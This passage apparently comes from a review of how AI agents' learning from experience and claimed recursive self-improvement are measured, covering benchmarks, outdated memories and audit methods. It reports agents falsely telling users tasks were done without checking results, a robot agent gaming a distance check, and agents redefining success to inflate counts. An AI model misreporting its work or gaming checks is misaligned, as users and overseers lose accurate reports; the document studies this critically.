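This comparison sets the best of about 25 people against each agent's average over a few runs. Suppose players' peaks average 60 with a standard deviation of 12 (invented numbers). The best of 25 would then score about 84 on average. An agent that averages 74 would beat the typical player by 14 points but score about 10 points below the best one. The top player is selected separately for each game, so the "top human" may be a different person from one game to the next. To treat people and agents the same way, the experimenters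 could give each agent 25 sequences and keep the best, or compare averages on both sides. Li and colleagues separately report an average over all participants, but their headline comparison uses the top players.

Even these selected players trail Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code on mean score (53.5 against 62.3) and gain (21.6 against 27.1). The people who reached the highest peak scores evidently made many weaker attempts along the way.

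Li and colleagues compared the actions in consecutive attempts at the fixed games and found an average similarity of 0.54 for the top three players and 0.66 for the agents. After an attempt that went worse than the one before, the players set a new personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents. One interpretation is that people try more varied strategies, whereas agents tend to stick with one that partly works. The similarity figures support this fairly well, but the personal bests are weaker evidence because choosing players for their high peaks favours people who happened to set new bests.

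### Does the learning gain add information?

A benchmark has little reason to report learning gain alongside score if the agents that score highest also improve most. Across the eleven backbones in OpenCode, the rankings by peak score and by learning gain have a correlation of about 0.85, where 1 would mean the same order. Qwen 3.8 Max moves up from fourth to first, Gemini 3.7 Flash drops from seventh to tenth, and four backbones keep the same rank.

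Part of this agreement is automatic, because a high late score raises both the peak and the gain. An agent that starts at s and improves steadily by g peaks at about s + g. If s and g were uncorrelated and had equal variance across agents, the peak and the gain would still have a correlation of about 0.7.

The rest seems to be real. An agent's early score is roughly its mean minus half its gain, if the middle attempts fall about halfway between the early and late ones. When the backbones are ranked by this estimate, those that started higher also tended to gain more, with a correlation of about 0.76. Calculating the gain involves subtracting the early score, which should if anything lower the correlation. Stronger models therefore appear to learn more in these games, though the "early" score covers the first two or three attempts and so already includes some learning.

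The gain is more informative when the backbone stays the same and the memory changes. With Kimi K3, EvoTest and the raw record have the same mean and nearly the same peak, but their gains are 1.8 and 16.9, respectively. EvoTest must have scored well early and then levelled off. It may have learned quickly from its first attempt, or its added components may have helped before it had any attempts to learn from. Only the attempt-by-attempt scores could distinguish these explanations.

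Improvement also means different things in fixed and re-shuffled games. In a fixed game, an agent can improve by repeating the moves that worked last time, without understanding why they worked. Li and colleagues therefore ran re-shuffled games in two ways, once with a new situation on each of ten attempts and once with the same situation every time. These are the learning slopes, in points per attempt:

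| Backbone | Same situation | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.50 | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 |

Claude Sonnet 5 improved fastest when the situation repeated, but its rate of improvement fell by more than half when the situation changed. With that change, Qwen 3.8 Max went from last to first. In a game about pleasing a series of bosses, Claude Opus 5 applied what it had learned from earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash tested each new boss's preferences from the beginning. Some agents kept choosing the same menu position after the menu changed.

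The ranking of the seven backbones by slope with new situations closely matches their ranking by peak score (a correlation of 0.89), while the ranking by slope with a repeated situation is, if anything, negatively correlated with peak score (−0.46). An agent can improve quickly on a repeated task by copying its own last success, which is of little use once the task changes. However, seven backbones are too few for firm conclusions, and Qwen's higher slope in the harder condition suggests that differences of 0.4 may be noise.

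## Learning over long sequences of work, and when the facts change

The games in the previous benchmarks last five or ten attempts, and their hidden rules normally stay the same throughout. A deployed agent may work for months on many different tasks, in an environment that other people keep changing. Long sequences therefore also test whether an agent can retain what it has learned, apply it to different tasks, and discard it when it is no longer true.

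### Retention, transfer and outdated experience

Suppose the support agent has learned to check the permission first when an export fails. Retention means it still does so after weeks of billing questions. Transfer means the lesson also helps with failed imports, which the same migration causes. Then the company repairs the migration, and exports start failing because of expired certificates. The agent's note was correct when the agent wrote it but is now wrong, which makes it outdated experience.

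Each of these has a measure:

retention = score on an old kind of task now − score on it just after learning

transfer = score on a different kind of task with the record − score without it

cost of outdated experience = score with a record that is still true − score with one that no longer is

The third measure doesn't show whether the agent would have been better off with no record. In an invented example, an agent fixes 90% of failed exports at the first attempt while its note is true, 30% once the note is false, and 50% with no note. The third measure is the 60-point drop from 90% to 30%, but deleting the false note would raise the success rate by only 20 points, to 50%.

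*AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured transfer directly by keeping the later test the same and varying what came before it. In one part, an agent questions a partner who knows the hidden explanation of a strange story. Five models tried each story with no preparation, and again after six other stories whose solutions they had seen. Only Qwen 3.6 Plus had a gain clearly above zero, rising from 24.5 to 37.1 points out of 100, and the test used only seven stories.

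In another part, Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94% of new problems after seeing a worked example of the same kind of problem with an explanation and code. When the example gave only the answer, it solved 6%. A person supplied the examples, so the agent wasn't learning from its own experience, but the difference suggests that an agent that records only its results will have little it can apply to new problems.

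### The Continual Learning Exam

In *Continual Learning Exam*, Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on professional work in which later steps build on earlier ones. More than 50 experts wrote 120 tasks from their own fields, each with five levels. In one task, a company uses an old version of a processor design. The agent first lists the fixes in later versions, then uses the list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapts a fix to the old design, prepares a security review, and writes a notice for customers who bought the affected chips.

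An agent must pass each level to unlock the next, and levels it never reaches count as failed. It passes a level only if it meets every item on a checklist, which averages 27 items. The model's weights stay fixed, but the harness can carry notes and skills through all 120 tasks. Zhao and colleagues ran 17 combinations of harness and backbone through the exam twice. In the first run, the agent could submit its work once per level. In the second, an agent that failed saw which broad category of the checklist it had failed and could submit again.

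The second submission raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. The best combination, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, went from 42.2% to 47.7% and finished all five levels in 23.3% of tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 gained much more, going from 27.0% to 40.2%. One combination did slightly worse on the second submission.

Some of these gains may come from retrying rather than learning, because the exam has no run in which agents submit a second time without feedback. Grading errors could also contribute. The grader is itself an AI agent, and it agreed with human judges on 96.9% of checklist items, but one item wrongly marked as failed is enough to fail a level. An agent could therefore fail a level because of a grading error and pass it on the second submission.

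### Does passing a later level show learning?

Later levels draw on earlier ones, so passing them might seem to show that the agent has learned. Here is how Opus 5 did in the second run:

| Level | Tasks in which it passed, out of 120 | Pass rate among tasks that reached this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 86% |
| 2 | 68 | 66% |
| 3 | 47 | 69% |
| 4 | 40 | 85% |
| 5 | 28 | 70% |

An agent that neither learned nor forgot anything, and had a constant 75% chance of passing any level, would finish 0.75⁵ = 23.7% of five-level tasks and pass 45.8% of levels. Opus 5's results are close to both numbers. The low share of finished tasks therefore results mostly from having to pass five levels in a row, and is not in itself evidence that the agent fails to learn.

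A steady pass rate also doesn't show that the agent learned nothing, because the levels get harder, which might hide real learning. But the tasks that reach level 4 are the ones the agent has handled well so far, which would keep the pass rate up even without learning.

When tasks get harder over time, an agent's scores can even fall while it is learning. In *MetaClaw*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran agents through simulated workdays of increasingly difficult computer tasks. In the 30-day part, daily accuracy was often above 50% in the first ten days and mostly below 30% in the last few, so subtracting early scores from late ones would suggest that the agents got worse. But a library of skills written by a language model from the agent's failures raised Kimi K2.5's average over the same 30 days from 21.4% to 28.3%.

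Differences between harnesses on the exam are just as hard to interpret. With the same six backbones, the Hermes harness passed 28.2% of levels in the second run and OpenClaw passed 16.8%. But Hermes was already ahead by 17 points at level 1 of the first run, before the agent had done any earlier level of the task. Unless lessons from other tasks explain that early lead, Hermes is better at getting work done, and its higher pass rate in the second run may not mean it is better at keeping experience.

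Zhao and colleagues suggest running the exam again with the harness reset to its starting state before each task. Comparing the two runs would measure what agents carry from one task to another. To measure learning within a task, an experimenter could compare an agent that had worked through levels 1 to 3 with one that started at level 4 with the necessary files already prepared, which the exam allows. Both agents would have the information they needed, so the comparison would isolate the effect of experience.

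### The same agent with and without experience

*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of comparison into ReScopeBench, a benchmark of 18 simulated workplaces such as a railway booking office and a hospital's appointment system. An agent does 16, 24 or 32 tasks in each workplace. It has to find out how the workplace is organized and what rules apply, and it can save its findings in memory files and written skills. At 26 points in total, something changes without notice, such as a directory moving or a new agency having to authorize a dispatch.

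Each of 20 models went through every workplace twice, from the same starting state and with the same tasks and changes. In one run, it kept its notes, its skills and a searchable history. In the other, the harness cleared all three between tasks. A program scored the results from 0 to 100. These are some of the scores, with averages calculated over all 20 models:

| Backbone | Without experience | With experience | With experience, first task after a change |
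|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25.9 | 81.1 | 50.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.9 | 77.5 | 42.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.9 | 75.0 | 46.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.6 | 66.2 | 30.3 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 18.2 | 64.6 | 39.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| Average | 18.4 | 59.8 | 35.6 |

The average gain from experience is about 41 points, which is strong evidence that current agents can learn over a few dozen tasks. The size of the gain depends partly on the design. Huang and colleagues limited the budget for looking things up so that an agent could not rediscover everything each time. With a larger budget, agents without experience would presumably do better.

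Scores drop sharply when something changes, and the score before the change doesn't reliably predict the size of the drop. GPT-5.5 and Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro gain almost the same amount from experience, but Doubao scores nearly 10 points higher on the first task after a change. GPT-6 Astra has the second-highest score with experience but only the ninth-highest after a change.

Huang and colleagues also examined what the agents had written down. They followed 487 cases in which an agent had recorded the relevant facts correctly before some of them changed. Over the next four tasks, the agents' records of the unchanged facts stayed between 88% and 91% correct, so retention was good. Only 21% of the changed facts were correct after the first task, rising to 65% after the fourth. (GPT-6 Astra judged the records, including its own. GPT-6.1 Sol agreed with about 99% of its decisions, but as both are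 OpenAI models they may share some errors.)

Much of this delay may come from agents not having seen the new facts yet. In a workplace where agents deliver files to directories, Huang and colleagues could check when each agent first read a new directory identifier. By the fourth task, agents had read 118 of the 122 new identifiers. They had recorded 104 of the 118 correctly by the end of the task in which they first read them. But after the fourth task, 26 of the 118 were missing from the agents' records or wrong. Agents had never recorded 12 of these correctly, and had recorded the other 14 correctly but later lost them.

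In one successful correction, GPT-5.5 started with a note that gave the directory for a report, along with five other details. After the directory moved, GPT-5.5 tried the old one, received an error, and added a warning to its notes. Two tasks later it looked up the new directory and updated the note, keeping the other five details. It then delivered the report correctly five more times without looking anything up.

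### Experience Rot: when the old way still seems to work

GPT-5.5 received an error when it used the old directory. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when there is no error. They built a small calendar, task list and mail service, each in two versions that differ in one detail. For example, the calendar's field for invitees is called "attendees" in one version and "guests" in the other. If an agent uses the wrong name, the calendar accepts the request, ignores the field and saves a meeting with nobody invited.

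All agents did the same final task under one of three conditions:

- With no experience, the agent had done no earlier task.
- With valid experience, it had just completed a similar task on the same version.
- With outdated experience, it had completed that task on the other version.

Each change ran in both directions, so neither version was easier overall. The agents could always search the current documentation and look at what the service had saved. Complete documentation explained everything. Incomplete documentation might state that priority is a number from 1 to 4 without explaining which end is urgent. In that case, the user had explained the meaning during the earlier task. These are the success rates for six models:

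| Documentation | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete | 88–100%, depending on the change | 100% | 26–49%, depending on the change |

When the documentation was incomplete, agents without experience had to guess, and their guesses often matched one of the two versions. They always succeeded when January was month 1, but 40% of the time when it was month 0. Agents with outdated experience always used the old meaning in their first request, so the 23% that succeeded must have noticed and corrected the mistake afterwards.

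Agents could have avoided the mistake when the documentation was complete, but many wrote "attendees" even when the tool's own description listed "guests". Agents with experience, whether valid or outdated, searched the documentation before their first request in at most 6% of runs. One model noticed that a field was no longer listed but used it anyway because it had worked before.

The agents told the user that the task was done in nearly all these failed runs, including 347 of the 348 with complete documentation. The service had replied that it accepted the request, as it would for a correct one, and most agents never checked what it had saved. They described the meeting they had asked for because they had seen nothing to suggest that the saved one was different. When agents used the old method and then checked the result, they corrected the mistake in 94 of 97 runs.

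The exact numbers warrant caution. The services are artificial, and Xu and colleagues planned most of the tests with complete documentation in advance, but not the tests with incomplete documentation. Most of the six models are small or fast, such as GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so stronger models may check more often. But silent failures do occur in real services. Xu and colleagues cite tests in which 44 of 61 rules that appeared only in written documentation failed without an error.

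### When a gain becomes a loss

A benchmark with fixed rules would cover only the first two columns of the incomplete-documentation results, where experience adds 37 points. It would miss the 40 points that the same experience takes away after a change. Both effects occur because the agent repeats what worked without checking.

Whether experience helps overall depends on how often things change. If q is the chance that the service has changed since the agent last used it, then

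expected gain from experience = (1 − q) × 37 − q × 40 = 37 − 77q

This is positive until q reaches about 48%. With complete documentation, an agent has less to gain from experience. At the middle of each range (94% without experience and about 38% with outdated experience), the gain disappears when the chance of a change reaches about 10%. Both thresholds may be too high, because the calculation treats all failures alike, and a failure that the agent reports as a success may do more damage than one the user knows about.

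More outdated experience made the loss worse. In another set of tests with complete documentation, agents with outdated experience succeeded 46% of the time after one earlier task, 33% after three and 26% after ten. With valid experience, success stayed between 97% and 100%, so a benchmark with fixed rules would show almost no difference between one earlier task and ten.

It would also miss large differences between models. In the main tests, all six models succeeded every time when their experience was valid. After a change, Qwen3.8-Flash nearly always recovered because it looked at the result after every request. MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Inkling never recovered when they had complete documentation.

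However, experience that helps under fixed rules doesn't always hurt when the rules change. In ReScopeBench, all 20 models scored higher on the first task after a change than they averaged without experience. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but there are good reasons to expect this result. Each change left much of the agent's knowledge valid, agents without experience had little budget to find things out again, and at least some outdated actions produced an error. Outdated knowledge is most dangerous when the old method fails without any visible sign and the agent doesn't routinely check whether it worked. Alchemy's unannounced rule change was easier to notice because the player could see what each potion did.

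### Would better record-keeping solve the problem?

One could object that these failures come from poor notes and that a better harness would prevent them. The way an agent keeps its experience does matter. When Xu and colleagues made the final task depend on information from the earlier one, outdated experience cost 53 points if it was in the conversation and between 20 and 30 if it was in notes or saved scripts. Better records also go with better results in ReScopeBench. In two workplaces, agents delivered 95% of requests when their notes contained everything needed and 71% when something was missing. (The requests may have differed in other ways too, so the notes need not explain the whole gap.)

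But the most obvious fixes did little. Adding the service's version to the memory file reduced the loss from outdated experience only from 27 points to 20. Telling the agent that the service had been updated raised success from 46% to 50%. An instruction to read the documentation led to 99% success when it was next to the request, but only 29% when it was in the general instructions at the start. When the documentation was incomplete, even the instruction next to the request led to only 25% success, because the documentation didn't contain the answer.

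Telling the agent to look at the saved result before reporting that it had finished helped in both situations. Success rose to 91% with complete documentation and 69% with incomplete documentation. A harness can enforce such a check, so the objection that a harness can repair much of the damage is correct. But it does so by making the agent test its records, which requires more calls to the model. The agents needed 6.5 and 10.6 calls per task, compared with about 3 for agents with valid experience.

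Checking everything can also leave too little of the budget for the work. In one ReScopeBench task, four models had a budget of 17 units to make four corrections, and their notes already contained all the information they needed. Looking up a record used 5 units and making a correction used 2. GPT-5.4 looked up three records and had enough left for only one correction. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 relied on their notes and made all four corrections, as did Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, which checked only the one record it had a warning about. An agent therefore needs some idea of which facts are likely to have changed.

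Another result from Xu and colleagues best supports the objection. They replaced the agent's own history of an earlier task with a hand-written one, in which the agent made a request and then checked what the service had saved. Because agents given this history copied the check along with the request, they succeeded 88% of the time after a change, compared with 46% for agents with their own history. Xu and colleagues warn that hand-written histories make agents look better than they are. The result also suggests that a harness should store each lesson together with a way to check it. The researchers did not test whether agents would write such checks into their own notes.

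Some outdated assumptions come from a model's training, so improving an agent's stored notes can't correct them. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave agents command-line tasks in a normal computer environment and in one where something they would take for granted, such as being able to write to a certain directory, was no longer true. The agents had no stored experience of these tasks, but on one set their average success fell from 84% to 53%. A model's success in the normal environment was a poor guide to how well it coped with the change. On another set, GPT-5.4-mini's success fell from 76% to 47%, while Kimi 2.6's fell from 74% to 61%. Singh and colleagues kept only changes that defeated a known solution, so the size of the drop doesn't show how much ordinary changes would matter. Further training in altered environments helped, including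 on altered tasks the models had not seen.

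## What a claim of self-improvement has to show

An agent that saves a useful note, and corrects it when the facts change, has learned from experience. Whether that amounts to self-improvement depends on the definition. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) counts any update that an agent brings about in its own weights or harness as self-improvement. By that standard, the support agent improves itself when it writes "check the permission first". Recursive self-improvement also requires the improver to get better. Researchers who report a self-improving system may therefore be making different claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

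### Four kinds of change

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, separate four kinds of change by what the system alters. On the support desk they might look like this:

- **Correcting one answer.** The agent notices that its reply names the wrong menu and fixes it before sending. Nothing carries over to the next ticket.
- **Keeping something for later tasks.** The agent saves a note or a script, edits its harness, or has its weights updated.
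- **Changing the improver.** The agent rewrites the routine by which it draws lessons from tickets.
- **Changing the standard of success.** The agent starts to count a ticket as resolved when the customer stops writing, when before it waited until the export worked.

This list describes what changed, not whether the change helped. A saved note can be useless, and a rewritten improver can be worse than the old one. A new standard of success needs particular care, because it can raise the share of tickets counted as "resolved" from 60% to 80% without making any more exports work.

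Cross-trial learning belongs to the second kind, although most of the benchmarks described so far let the agent keep what it has learned only until the sequence ends. The agent's routine for learning from a trial usually stays the same throughout. Even when the rules let the agent revise that routine, the score doesn't show whether it did.

### Five claims and their evidence

Chen and colleagues also distinguish a claim about the final system from four claims about the process that produced it. They assume a loop in which an improver proposes changes, a judge scores them, and the system keeps some. Development scores are the scores used to decide which changes to keep. An audit is a separate test that plays no part in those decisions.

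| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Better product: the final agent beats the initial one | An audit of both on held-out tasks, with equal budgets and an independent grader | Higher development scores, or a count of accepted changes |
| Accumulation: gains build up over the rounds | An audit of each retained version on a fixed set of tasks | An audit of the final version only |
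| Repeatability: the loop produces gains when run again | At least two audited reruns of the whole loop, with the variation between them | Repeated tests of one final agent |
| Better improver: a later improver produces better successors than an earlier one | A swap test | A better final agent, or the ability to edit the improver |
| Compounding: the improver's gains themselves grow | Repeated swap tests with growing gains, and the total cost | Accelerating development scores, or a few good rounds |

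Suppose the support agent goes through ten rounds and ends up fixing 80% of failed exports at the first attempt, compared with 50% at the start. If the company audits only the final version, it can't tell steady progress from one lucky edit in round 2 followed by eight rounds without improvement. Testing the final agent five times shows how much its score varies between tests, but not whether running the loop again would produce a similar gain. The agent may also have become better at fixing exports without becoming better at working out what to change next.

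Accepted changes are poor evidence of self-improvement, even when each one has passed a demanding test. Chen and colleagues describe a robotics project that accepted a new skill only after it passed replays, trials on fresh scenes and a held-out task. Over 123 rounds, the robot never succeeded at the project's target task. One check counted an object as reached once the arm was within a certain distance of it, and the agent learned to stop exactly at that distance.

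A later claim can be true when an earlier one is false. A loop may reliably end with a better agent even though some rounds make it worse. An improver can get better while the agent's scores stay flat, for instance because the agent is already near the maximum score. The first three claims can all be true of a loop whose improver never changes, and those three may be all a company needs if it wants a better support agent.

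A better product also doesn't show that the loop itself was responsible, because spending the same money on extra attempts or a wider search might have achieved as much. Attributing the improvement to the loop requires a comparison with these alternatives at equal budget, as with the retry controls described earlier.

### Selection among noisy scores

Three propositions by Chen and colleagues explain why a rising score can mislead. The first imagines a loop that can't improve anything. It scores the initial agent and N proposed changes, all equally good, and accepts a proposal whenever it scores higher than the current version. If the errors in the scores are independent and come from the same distribution, the i-th version to be scored has a 1 in i chance of being the highest so far. The expected number of accepted changes is therefore

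1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

With 99 proposals, an average of 4.2 changes are accepted. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the development score also rises by 2.51σ on average, because the highest of 100 random draws lies about that far above the mean.

If the support agent's true fix rate is 60% and each version is tested on 100 tickets, σ is about 4.9 points. Ninety-nine worthless edits would then produce about four apparent improvements and a total apparent gain of about 12 points, but the expected gain on fresh tickets would be zero.

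Real loops usually test every version on the same tasks, so the errors in the versions' scores overlap. A run of easy tickets raises every version's score alike, and if the errors overlapped completely, the loop would accept nothing. The 12 points are therefore a reference value, not a forecast. Reusing the same tasks creates another problem, because the improver can learn from earlier scores what scores well on those particular tasks.

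Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, measured the effect in a working loop. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that classifies types of forest cover. Each run lasted 200 rounds and used the same evaluation set throughout. Sun and colleagues checked every accepted change on 50,000 other examples, and called a promotion false if performance there had stayed the same or fallen. These are some of the results over 30 runs with an evaluation set of 2,000 examples:

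| Rule for accepting a change | Promotions per run | False promotions, all runs | True gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a population of the best versions | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 |
| Take the best of the eight if it beats the current version | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Test each change at the 5% significance level | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Divide the 5% equally among all 1,600 possible tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
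| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

The first rule had the worst rate, with 20.7% of its promotions false. REUSE, the method that Sun and colleagues propose, had none. It tells the improver only which change it accepted, if any, and never the scores. The improver can then learn about the evaluation set only from the history of verdicts, and it is possible to count those histories. In round t, with p promotions so far and K candidates per round, a candidate is allowed an error probability of

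δ = α ÷ [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)]

where α is the permitted chance of any false promotion in the whole run, and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to place the p promotions among the earlier rounds. With α = 5% and eight candidates, δ is about 0.0016 in the first round. By round 100, after three promotions, it is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. REUSE thus accepts large early improvements fairly easily and then becomes extremely strict. The equal division allows only 0.00003 from the start, which probably explains why it missed so much real progress. The guarantee holds only if the evaluation set is a random sample of the target tasks and nothing but the verdicts reaches the improver.

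These results count against using accepted changes as evidence that improvements accumulate, since up to a fifth of those changes brought no gain. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that the final product is better. Taking the best of eight gave almost the same true gain as REUSE, and its evaluation set overstated that gain by only 0.43 points. However, this was one classification task with a weak proposer, and tests of agents seldom have 2,000 examples. Chen and colleagues report that the coding agent Mendel Gödel Machine raised its accuracy from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks on which it evolved. It gained 10.0 and 13.3 points on two held-out benchmarks. Because the benchmarks differ in difficulty, the gap of about 30 points does not measure overfitting alone, but the gain on the 60 tasks was clearly a poor predictor of the gains elsewhere.

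### Errors that evaluators share

New tasks don't help if the grader makes the same mistakes as the judge that guided the loop. The second proposition of Chen and colleagues splits the development judge's error into random noise and a bias b, such as a taste for long, confident answers. The audit grader shares a fraction λ of that bias. If the rest of its error averages out to zero, then

audited gain − true gain = λ × (bias in favour of the final agent − bias in favour of the initial agent)

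on average. Suppose a language model grades the support agent's replies, and over ten rounds the agent learns to sound sure of itself. The true rate of fixed exports rises by 2 points, while the judge's bias in the agent's favour rises by 20 (all invented numbers). An audit by the same judge on new tickets has λ = 1 and shows a gain of 22 points. A different model that shares half the bias shows 12. Only a check of whether the export ran, with λ = 0, shows the true 2 points.

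Using another company's model as the grader doesn't guarantee a low λ. In a self-play experiment that Chen and colleagues cite, a model's own judge passed 72% of its answers at first and 94% later, while the share that matched the hidden correct answers stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted many of the wrong answers. The only way to estimate λ is to compare the grader with a reference that doesn't share its bias, such as a program that checks the result or a panel of experts. Such a reference usually exists for games and code. Claims of self-improvement in essays and advice are harder to verify, however many new tasks the audit includes, because these areas often lack one.

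### A swap test, worked through

The third proposition concerns the improver. Suppose the support agent's improver is a routine that reads a week of failed tickets and edits the harness. It runs for five rounds and also rewrites itself along the way. After the last round, the company tries both the original and the rewritten improver on two versions of the agent, with the same tickets to learn from and the same budget. It tests the results on held-out tickets. The numbers are invented, and each is an average over many repetitions:

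| Starting agent | Before the round | After a round with the original improver | After a round with the rewritten improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 50% | 54% | 54% |
| Agent after four rounds | 70% | 80% | 80% |

The five-round run includes only two of these combinations. The original improver working on the initial agent produced a gain of 4 points, and the rewritten improver working on the later agent produced a gain of 10. The agent did improve, from 50% to 80%, but the rewritten improver was no better than the original. Its gain was larger because the agent had gained access to the permission logs in round 3, which made any lesson about permissions worth more, whichever improver wrote it. Someone who saw only the run would wrongly conclude that the improver had become two and a half times as productive.

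Each row of the table is a swap test, in which both improvers work on the same agent with the same budget. An improver could do better on one row and worse on the other, so a claim should specify whether it applies to a particular starting agent or to an average over several.

Chen and colleagues prove that watching the loop can't replace this test when the agent's current state determines which improver it has. Let g(s, I) be the expected gain when improver I works on agent s. A run reveals g only for the pairs that occur in it. The data would be exactly the same if the choice of improver made no difference, so that every improver got from agent s whatever gain the actual one got. Repeating the run doesn't help, because no repetition pairs an agent with a different improver. Watching the loop can also hide a real improvement in the improver, because a better improver may add less than the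 old one did if the agent it works on has little left to gain.

The proof assumes that the experimenter can separate an improver from its agent and combine it with another agent. If one backbone both answers tickets and edits the harness, the experimenter can have the new backbone edit a copy of the old agent. Starting from two agents with equal scores isn't enough, because one may be much easier to improve than the other. Chen and colleagues therefore don't count a transfer experiment that moved the working agent of HyperAgents, a self-modifying system, along with its improver.

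Researchers more often compare a loop that can change its improver with one that can't. This tests whether being able to change the improver leads to better results over a whole run. But the two loops soon work on different agents, and the first loop could pull ahead because of a good improver in round 2 and still finish with an improver no better than the original.

The few published swap tests have mixed results. Chen and colleagues report that the updated improver of a system called MetaRSI added 7.2 points to an agent, while the original improver added 4.9 to an identical copy. STOP, which rewrites its own code-improving program, produced a better improver with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. AIDE² compared an agent it had discovered with one that people had designed, using each as the improver in three runs. The runs finished at 0.780 with the discovered agent and 0.782 with the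 human-designed one, a result the researchers called inconclusive. Together, these tests provide some evidence that a system can produce a better improver, but they don't establish compounding, which would require a series of swap tests in which each new improver beat the last by a larger margin.

### What 90 studies report

To find out how often researchers supply such evidence, Chen and colleagues collected preprints posted up to 17 October 2026 whose title or abstract used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant. Of 173 records, 114 described an experiment with a working loop, and 90 of those called their own system recursively self-improving. Among these 90:

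| Evidence reported | Studies |
|---|---|
| Final agent tested on tasks unused for any selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Comparison with another use of the same budget | 33 of 90 (37%) |
| Two or more audited reruns of the loop | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Audits across rounds, where the study claims accumulation | 27 of 45 (60%) |
| Swap test at equal budget, where the study claims a better improver | 4 of 26 (15%) |

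Reruns are probably scarce because they are expensive, since one run may involve training models or thousands of attempts by agents. Expense explains the missing swap tests less well. A swap test can consist of one round with each improver, and 23 of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver had already run some related comparison. Of these 23, four ran a full swap test, three used the same starting agent without stating that the budgets were equal, seven compared a changing improver with a fixed one, and nine did something else, such as fixing the evaluator. The comparison favoured the new system in 22 of the 23, but most of these comparisons couldn't have shown whether a later improver beats an earlier one.

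The 60% figure is probably too high. An AI assistant did most of the coding, and when a person independently coded a random sample of 30 studies, a third reader sided with the person in 174 of 177 disagreements. Among the 22 studies in the final sample that called their own systems recursively self-improving, 45% had tested on tasks not used for selection and 14% had audited reruns. Both shares are lower, but the gap between them remains. The count of four swap tests is more reliable because a person coded all the improver comparisons without seeing the earlier codes.

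The search also missed systems that improve themselves without using the phrase. Chen and colleagues therefore examined 20 well-known works from a survey, almost all of them outside the search. Eight claimed a better improver, but only STOP had a swap test. For the others, nobody can yet tell from the published results whether the improver got better.

### Does an agent have to manage its own learning?

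Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that self-improvement will stall unless agents take over part of the work of improving themselves. They call the ability to do this metacognition, a term from psychology for monitoring and directing one's own thinking. In a learning agent, metacognition has three parts: knowing what the agent can do and which ways of learning suit which tasks, planning what and how to learn, and judging afterwards whether the plan worked. Metacognition is intrinsic when the agent makes these decisions and extrinsic when they follow a procedure written by people.

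Liu and van der Schaar conclude that an agent has to be able to revise how it learns if it is to keep improving across many fields without human help. A fixed learning procedure depends on assumptions about the tasks and the learner. STaR, for example, fine-tunes a model on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning reaches the right answer. This works for problems with known answers, but it can't teach fine motor skills. A procedure can also stop working as the agent gets better. A loop in which the agent checks its own answers stops being useful once the agent can produce solutions that it can't reliably judge. In both cases, a person has to redesign the loop.

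Liu and van der Schaar's main example is Voyager, a Minecraft agent that builds a library of skills. It chooses its next task based on what it can already do, and it outperformed a version that followed an expert-designed curriculum. But Voyager learns every skill by the same fixed method, and Liu and van der Schaar find that few systems, if any, adapt how they learn.

One objection is that a fixed procedure can produce a better learner without the learner managing any of the process. DeepMind's AdA learned to adapt through an outer loop that people had designed. A fixed search over possible improvers could likewise find a better one, and a swap test would detect the gain regardless of who directed the search. Liu and van der Schaar could answer that people would still have to redesign the search when it stopped working. That is a plausible prediction about the limits of fixed procedures,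 but Voyager's success in one game is weak evidence for it, and Liu and van der Schaar accept that their hypothesis still needs systematic study.

Giving the agent control over its own changes also risks leaving it unable to generalise to new data. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, analyse a learner that alters itself whenever the change looks beneficial on the limited data it has. In their example, the learner sorts points on a line into two classes with a polynomial, and may raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its results. With no limit on the degree, the learner can eventually fit any set of labels, so a good fit is no evidence that it will classify new points correctly. Wang and colleagues prove that a learner keeps its general guarantee of learning from enough data if and only if there is a limit on the complexity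 of all the rules it could ever reach by changing itself. They propose accepting a change only if it improves results on separate data by a set margin and keeps the learner under a cap on complexity.

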